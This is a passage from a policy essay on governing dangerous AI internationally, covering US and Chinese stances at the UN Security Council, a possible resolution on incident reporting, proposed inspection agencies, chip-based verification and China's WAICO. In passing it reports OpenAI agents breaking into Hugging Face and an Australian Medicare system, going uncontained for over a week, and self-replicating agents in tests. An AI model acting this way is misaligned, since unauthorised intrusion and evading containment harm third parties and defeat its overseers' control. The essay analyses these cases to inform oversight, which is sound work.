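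This was already US policy before the meeting. In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, had rejected a global framework and urged partnerships among market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The position was unpopular in New York, where President Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the White House and its allies as isolated in insisting that AI should accelerate without government ground rules.

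China took almost the opposite position. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that AI should be shared by all humanity and warned against "digital hegemony", according to The News International. A Chinese-language Xinhua report says he also called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI's risks, and for people to keep the final decision in military uses. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a stronger voice for developing countries. He objected to exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides, and invited more states to join China's new AI organization in Shanghai.

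The United States may not be the only obstacle. In China's statement, Fu supported the UN as the main channel but did not offer to accept a binding resolution or foreign inspectors. Much of the speech was about access to technology, which American export restrictions limit. A stronger voice for developing countries would also suit the General Assembly, where they have a majority, better than the Security Council, where five countries hold vetoes.

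Neither side had moved much by the Council's open debate on technology and conflict on 24 November. Fu again called the UN the main channel and warned against "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Kilani's *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that France again said no state or company could deal with the risks alone.

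The Council also lacks investigators of its own. In an essay published five weeks after the meeting, Barrot still wrote that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, although the outside investigators had already corrected part of that account. The error is small, but the minister who convened the Council was relying on roughly the company's first version of events.

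The Security Council can set up bodies to investigate. After the Gulf War of 1991, it created a commission that inspected Iraq's weapons sites and destroyed much of what it found. But Iraq had just lost a war and accepted the inspections as a condition of the ceasefire. No permanent member would accept such inspections of its own companies.

### What a resolution on AI could add

A more realistic resolution would leave enforcement to national governments, as Resolution 1540 does. It could oblige every state to criminalize the use of AI to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It could also oblige states to require developers on their territory to report an agent's unauthorized access to outside systems within 72 hours. States would then have to warn any other country affected. In the Medicare case, the US government would have had to pass OpenAI's report on to Australia.

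An obvious objection is that the Security Council would add nothing. The United States and China can each veto a resolution, so one could pass only if both were willing to regulate their developers, and in that case they could do so through their own laws.

A resolution could not force rules on either country, so the objection is partly right. But a government may be willing to accept a rule for its own companies only if its rival does the same, and Amodei's argument about pacing AI development depends on this kind of reciprocity. A resolution would bind both countries on the same day. It would also apply to any country where a frontier developer started up later, even if that country signed nothing.

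The duty to warn other countries is the one national law is least likely to impose. It is also easier for governments to accept than inspections, because they would not have to admit inspectors. The United States and China have already agreed to tell each other about some incidents, so they might agree to tell other governments too. However, that agreement also reduces their need for the Council.

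A resolution's wording would affect how long it lasted. The duties in Resolution 1540 have no end date, but the committee that oversees them exists only for fixed terms. The joint team on Syria also had a fixed term, and it ended after Russia vetoed its renewal. If the duties in an AI resolution had no end date, any of the Council's five permanent members could veto their repeal.

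## Creating a new international body

Governments could also write a new treaty and set up an organization to deal with the most dangerous AI. The case for this rests on four claims: nothing less would close the gaps, the countries that host frontier developers would join, the body could check whether members kept their promises, and its benefits would outweigh the risks of capture, rigidity and delay.

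### Why the UN's advisers held back in 2024

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of outside experts, and asked it to consider, among other things, whether AI needed its own agency. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a small AI office, but not an agency. The UN has since created versions of all three.

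Their two main reasons were that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organization. The experts also wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within about a year. Governments' lack of interest is weak evidence about whether the world needs an agency. But the lack of a convincing case was a fair objection in 2024, when most of the evidence on these risks came from laboratory tests.

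The advisers said governments might need a stronger institution if the risks became more serious and concentrated. They suggested three thresholds: the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". The Hugging Face incident came close to the first two. OpenAI failed to contain its agents for more than a week, and for days Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. But OpenAI eventually stopped the agents and admitted they were its own, so a government could reasonably say that neither threshold had been crossed.

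The advisers also admitted that waiting for a threat to emerge may mean responding too late. They proposed that the scientific panel keep watch for one. But the panel the UN later set up does not prescribe policy, so it could report that AI had crossed a threshold without telling governments to create an agency.

Some of the work a new agency would do could be done without one. A coordinating office could pass on warnings, and national laws or a Security Council resolution could require developers to report incidents. But no existing body has a standing power to inspect a developer's data centre, or to confirm to one country that a training run in another has stopped. The argument that only a new agency could do the work is therefore strong for inspections but weak for incident reporting.

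A new body might not need a treaty. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up without a treaty in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members review one another's controls, and banks are wary of countries that it publicly criticizes. A similar group for AI could start work much sooner than a treaty organization.

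### Inspecting, certifying or halting

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would write safety standards for the largest training runs, monitor companies and data centres, and send inspectors. It would also help poorer countries use AI, much as the IAEA helps its members with nuclear medicine and power. Belfield expects the agency to grow in stages, starting with national institutes that test models and compare methods, and ending with inspections.

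In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager and colleagues (2023) prefer to certify governments. Their proposed organization would check whether each country's regulator met a common standard and leave the regulator to deal with companies, much as ICAO audits national aviation authorities. Members would enforce the standard by refusing to import goods that depend on AI from uncertified countries and refusing to sell those countries advanced chips.

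The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, wants to stop the most dangerous AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which it published in 2025, describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations (a hundredth of the threshold in California's law), monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 processors, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing models.

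| Risk | Inspection agency | Certified national regulators | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Could test new large models, but not recall open-weight ones | Could require tests and limits on publishing weights | Prevents stronger models, but existing ones could still spread |
| Loss of control | Could check safeguards and logs if the treaty allowed it | Could require monitoring of internal tests | Prevents more capable agents, but not accidents with present ones |
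| Mass persuasion | Little, because small models can persuade | Could require developers to test and report | Little, for the same reason |
| Automated AI research | Could see the computing power used, but not the ideas | Could require regular figures from developers | Its main target, but the hardest part to verify |
| Capabilities that affect several sectors | Could test a whole model before release | Could require such tests nationally | Prevents stronger hacking models, but not dependence on one product |

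Certification could cover the most risks because national regulators can use their own police, courts and knowledge of local companies. But its effectiveness depends on those regulators. If the organization had certified the United States in the spring of 2026 based on the country's published rules, the attack on Hugging Face would probably have happened anyway, since no rule required OpenAI to monitor the agents' reasoning. An inspection agency could examine the company directly, but it would need far more staff and much greater trust.

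The proposed halt would be the most effective against automated AI research, if it held. But it would mean giving up a great deal to address persuasion, and it would do nothing about a flaw in a model that hospitals already use.

### The nuclear analogy and its critics

Guterres, the Pope and several AI companies raised or supported the idea of an "IAEA for AI" in 2023. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a type of weapon, that software is hard to detect, that private companies do most of the work, and that experts disagree about the danger. The UN's advisers added that, unlike nuclear weapons, weapons based on AI may be neither expensive to build nor difficult to hide.

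Belfield replies that the critics are describing the finished model. Training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, and there are few suppliers. Each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The critics are right about finished models and Belfield is right about training, since an inspector could find the data centre that trained a frontier model much more easily than a copy of the model on somebody's server.

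The IAEA mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not making them. The five recognized nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they have agreed to open. An AI agency built the same way would exempt the United States and China, the countries it would most need to inspect.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a better precedent in this respect. Its treaty applies the same ban to every member, and its inspectors watched the United States destroy its declared chemical weapons, a job finished in 2023. But the law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the treaty let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. An AI treaty would probably come with the same exception, which could cover much of what a frontier developer does.

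Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear policy can be useful even where the comparison fails, because finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is informative. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is an example. The United States proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear activities, but it would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

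### Whether the United States and China would join

The main incentive Belfield proposes is access to chips. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", the few countries that make advanced AI chips and the machinery to produce them would sell large quantities only to countries that met the agency's standards. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country couldn't rely on a stockpile for long. The agreement would put a lot of pressure on countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which want large data centres and must import the chips.

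It would put almost no pressure on the United States, which designs the chips and controls who may buy them. For China the effect could go either way. American export controls already deny it the best chips, so the agreement would offer a way to regain access to them. But Chinese companies are building their own, and an agency that relied on American chips for leverage would look to Beijing rather like the Baruch Plan. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies, without China, is more likely.

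Such an agency could still be valuable, because it would cover most of the leading developers. But it would have trouble keeping them. American companies would complain that they had to submit to inspections while their Chinese rivals did not, and Congress would take their complaints seriously.

Belfield was writing in September 2024, when a presidential order still required American developers to report large training runs. The plan was to harmonize national rules of that kind, but the order, the most important of them, was revoked four months later. The White House has since told the Security Council that it rejects any "new global governance structure" for AI.

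Supporters can reply that governments sometimes change their minds about international control very quickly. The historical studies in Hatz's review describe how senior officials between 1944 and 1951 seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive. According to one of those studies, the superpowers agreed on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other, and an AI agreement may need a similar shared fear. A frightening enough incident could produce that fear. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that the political will for its treaty does not yet exist.

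Of the host countries, the United States would not join at present, and it is doubtful that China would, as it has not offered to accept foreign inspectors.

### What inspectors could check

Large training runs are the easiest thing to verify. The table shows roughly how many H100 processors a developer would need to finish a run in 90 days, assuming each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

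| Size of training run | Where the threshold comes from | Processors needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | California's law | About 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | The EU's AI Act | About 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^24 operations | The proposed halt | About 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

A site that draws 45 megawatts uses as much electricity as a town. Satellites can detect its cooling equipment and power lines, and its owner has to buy the chips from a supplier. But a site with 320 processors could fit inside an ordinary office building. The halt proposal sets its limit at 16 processors because a cluster of that size would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

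Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip an identity number and recording every sale in a registry. At a minimum, six companies could supply the reports: Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips to see whether they were where the registry listed them. If the registry held ten million chips and someone had diverted the 32,000 needed for the largest run in the table, a random check of 1,000 chips would have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. The chance would fall to 3% if someone had diverted only 320.

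Inspectors could do some checks remotely. They can send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A similar test can show whether a chip is running an undeclared computation without revealing what the computation is. Belfield would use physical inspections mainly to confirm that nobody had tampered with the chip features these tests rely on. The remote methods need much more testing before a government would rely on them for its security.

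Progress in software will weaken this scheme. The efficiency of AI algorithms has been roughly tripling each year, according to the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues described earlier. At that rate, a model that takes 32,000 processors to train today would take about 400 in four years. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction would cover more universities and small companies with nothing to hide. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme depends on frontier models continuing to need more and more computing power.

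### What inspectors could not check

A better training method can be short enough to send in an email. In the late 1930s, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their work on nuclear fission secret, with mixed results at best, according to one of the studies in Hatz's review. Another study describes how Soviet spies got past the security of the wartime bomb project at Los Alamos. If armed guards and censors could not contain research ideas, an inspector who visits a company a few times a year is unlikely to know which ones it has. The halt proposal would rely on interviews, intelligence services and protection for whistleblowers to detect banned research. These might expose a large programme but would probably miss a few people with a good idea.

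How a company uses models internally is nearly as hard to verify. An inspector counting chips at OpenAI in July 2026 would have found declared processors in a declared data centre, but the hardware would not have shown that the agents running on it were breaking into another company. The inspector would have needed the agents' logs and a way to search them to discover that. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Australian Medicare breach, even though it had the logs.

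An agency could demand such logs if its treaty allowed it, and its staff could work inside companies as METR's did at Anthropic. That would be the most useful kind of inspection for loss of control and automated research, but also the most intrusive. Developers would worry about their trade secrets, and governments about spies among the inspectors. Belfield notes that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for similar reasons.

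The thresholds in these proposals would not cover small models. A self-replicating agent that runs on one rented processor, or on a chain of television boxes, would be far below all of them. The claim that a new body could verify compliance is therefore mostly true for large training runs but mostly false for persuasion, self-replication and the exchange of research ideas.

### Capture, rigidity and delay

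*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws lessons from the history of other international organizations. It finds that a central body has more political weight than a scattered group and costs governments less to take part in. The lower cost matters most to small countries that cannot send diplomats to a dozen forums. A well-designed central body can also stop countries and companies from taking each issue to whichever forum suits them.

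Cihon and colleagues warn, however, that central institutions are slow to set up and change. Strict rules also tend to deter countries from joining, while rules mild enough for every country to accept may achieve little. They conclude that a good central body covering a coherent set of issues could be better than fragmentation, but getting stuck with a bad one could be worse.

The industry could capture the agency if inspectors hope to work for the companies they inspect, a problem Karpf raised about outside evaluators. The agency could limit this risk by taking money only from governments and barring inspectors from jobs at companies they had inspected. The job ban would be expensive, given what the companies pay. Governments could also capture the agency, since a powerful member might use it to slow a rival's companies or learn their secrets.

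A fairly good way to keep the treaty from being too rigid is to have it set out the duties and leave numbers, such as computing thresholds, to a technical committee that meets often. The IMO already updates its technical rules without waiting for every country to ratify them. But the treaty could still fail to cover new kinds of danger. For example, a treaty about training runs would give an agency little authority over a risk that arose after training, when thousands of ordinary AI agents worked together.

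Delay is harder to remedy, as the next table shows.

| Body | First serious step | Treaty opened for signature | In force | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | President Eisenhower's proposal, December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 18 ratifications, including three of five named powers |
| OPCW | Working group in Geneva, 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 65 ratifications |
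| Nuclear test ban organization | Negotiations, January 1994 | September 1996 | Not yet | Ratification by all 44 named countries |

The IAEA took three years and seven months to open, and it began with modest powers. Its members did not agree on the model for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s. If governments had started on an AI agency in November 2026, it would open in the summer of 2030 at the IAEA's pace, or in late 2043 at the OPCW's. By contrast, Claude's role in Anthropic's research changed greatly within six months.

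The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how strict ratification rules can keep a treaty from taking effect. Its negotiators wanted every country that might build a bomb to join, so they listed 44 countries with nuclear reactors or research programmes and required all of them to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. They included India even though it said during the talks that it would not sign. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect small secret tests. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

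A requirement like this is hard to meet even when most countries are willing. If each of the 44 countries had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, there would be only about a 10% chance that all of them would. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by requiring ratification only from the countries that host frontier developers, currently two, but either one could then block the treaty alone.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force, but its preparatory commission has already built a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. The commission cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect. An AI agency could begin the same way, by tracking chips and comparing methods for testing AI systems while governments debated whether to allow inspections.

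Whether the benefits outweigh these risks depends a lot on the body's design. A small body that verified large training runs and could take on more tasks later seems worth its risks. A large one with authority over every use of AI would take longer to create, give governments more power to abuse and be harder to correct.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has founded an international organization for AI cooperation, WAICO. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance.

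The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the first signatories. Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya also signed. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) places all 29 in the Global South, a label that fits Russia and Serbia poorly. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. Xinhua reports 38 signatories by November, and the United States is not among them.

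China ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's text of the decision, and was the first country to do so. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, the opposite of the test ban treaty's approach. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who went through the agreement article by article, warns that the organization could start work with three members and, if few others joined, would be hardly more than an arrangement between China and a couple of partners.

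The stated aims are broad. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the organization will promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Addressing AI's risks together is one of four purposes in the agreement, as Magliveras describes it. The others are making AI available to all, creating a fair environment for its development, and narrowing the divide between countries that have the technology and those that don't.

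Its functions are much narrower than those aims:

- matching countries that need AI products and services with those that can supply them
- helping members build skills
- aligning national strategies, rules and technical standards
- encouraging joint research and open-source AI
- supporting the UN's work on AI governance and cooperating with other organizations.

The list does not include inspecting a developer, demanding its records, receiving incident reports or stopping a training run. The agreement, like the UN panel and the Global Dialogue, covers only civilian AI.

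The organization does slightly better than most sector agencies on the first question of the mandate test, because addressing AI risks is one of its purposes. It fails the second because nobody has to give it information. On the third, it can coordinate rules, and Magliveras thinks it might also produce binding principles without a new treaty. That would require a generous reading of its power to "align and coordinate", and members that disliked the principles could dispute them or leave with a year's notice.

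The organization would get its money from paid projects and from members' contributions, set on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. It may also accept funds from companies and individuals if its Council approves and the money does not distort its purposes. These conditions protect the organization only if the Council enforces them. For example, a Chinese AI company could become an important donor to the body that coordinates the rules for its products.

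The Council is supposed to decide by consensus. If it can't, it decides by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. If all 38 signatories ratified, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 votes could pass a decision. China would have no formal veto, but it is likely to have great influence over the organization, which will be based in Shanghai.

The organization's support for open-source AI could make self-replication slightly more dangerous. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a communications body of former Soviet countries, lists this support among the organization's main functions. Open-source AI benefits poorer countries by giving them models that they can adapt and run themselves, but self-replicating agents can run on the same models, as the Palisade tests showed. The organization could reduce the danger by agreeing on tests that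 developers should run before publishing weights.

It has China's participation, which an American-led body would probably lack. China could use the organization to set safety standards for its own companies and the many countries that use their models. The Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it might be able to set up a voluntary channel for incident reports without a new treaty. But the Chinese government has given little sign that it plans to do either. In November its spokesman said that the organization would focus on practical cooperation and building skills in the Global South.

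The organization currently lacks the powers to close any of the gaps, and it might widen the political one. If the United States and its allies later founded an inspection agency, countries could choose between a demanding body and a lenient one. Cihon and colleagues thought a good central institution should prevent this kind of forum shopping.

### Guterres's one-year deadline

On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). This goes further than his advisers' proposals two years earlier for a panel, a dialogue and an office, none of which can oversee anyone. But such a framework would not necessarily include a new agency. Outside auditors with a legal right to examine developers might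 be enough, if governments agreed on who would appoint them and who would see the results.

Guterres will not be able to press for a new agency as Secretary-General after his term ends on 31 December. One of the candidates to succeed him wants the world to regulate AI as it does nuclear technology. A Secretary-General who believed in the idea could commission a draft, bring governments together and keep the subject in the news, but only states can create or fund an agency.

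Countries can negotiate a treaty within a year, though that is very little time. In December 2016, the UN General Assembly voted to start talks on a complete ban on nuclear weapons. Negotiators met in March 2017 and adopted a treaty that July by 122 votes to 1, and it took effect in January 2021. The negotiators moved quickly partly because the countries with nuclear weapons stayed away, and none of those countries has joined the treaty.
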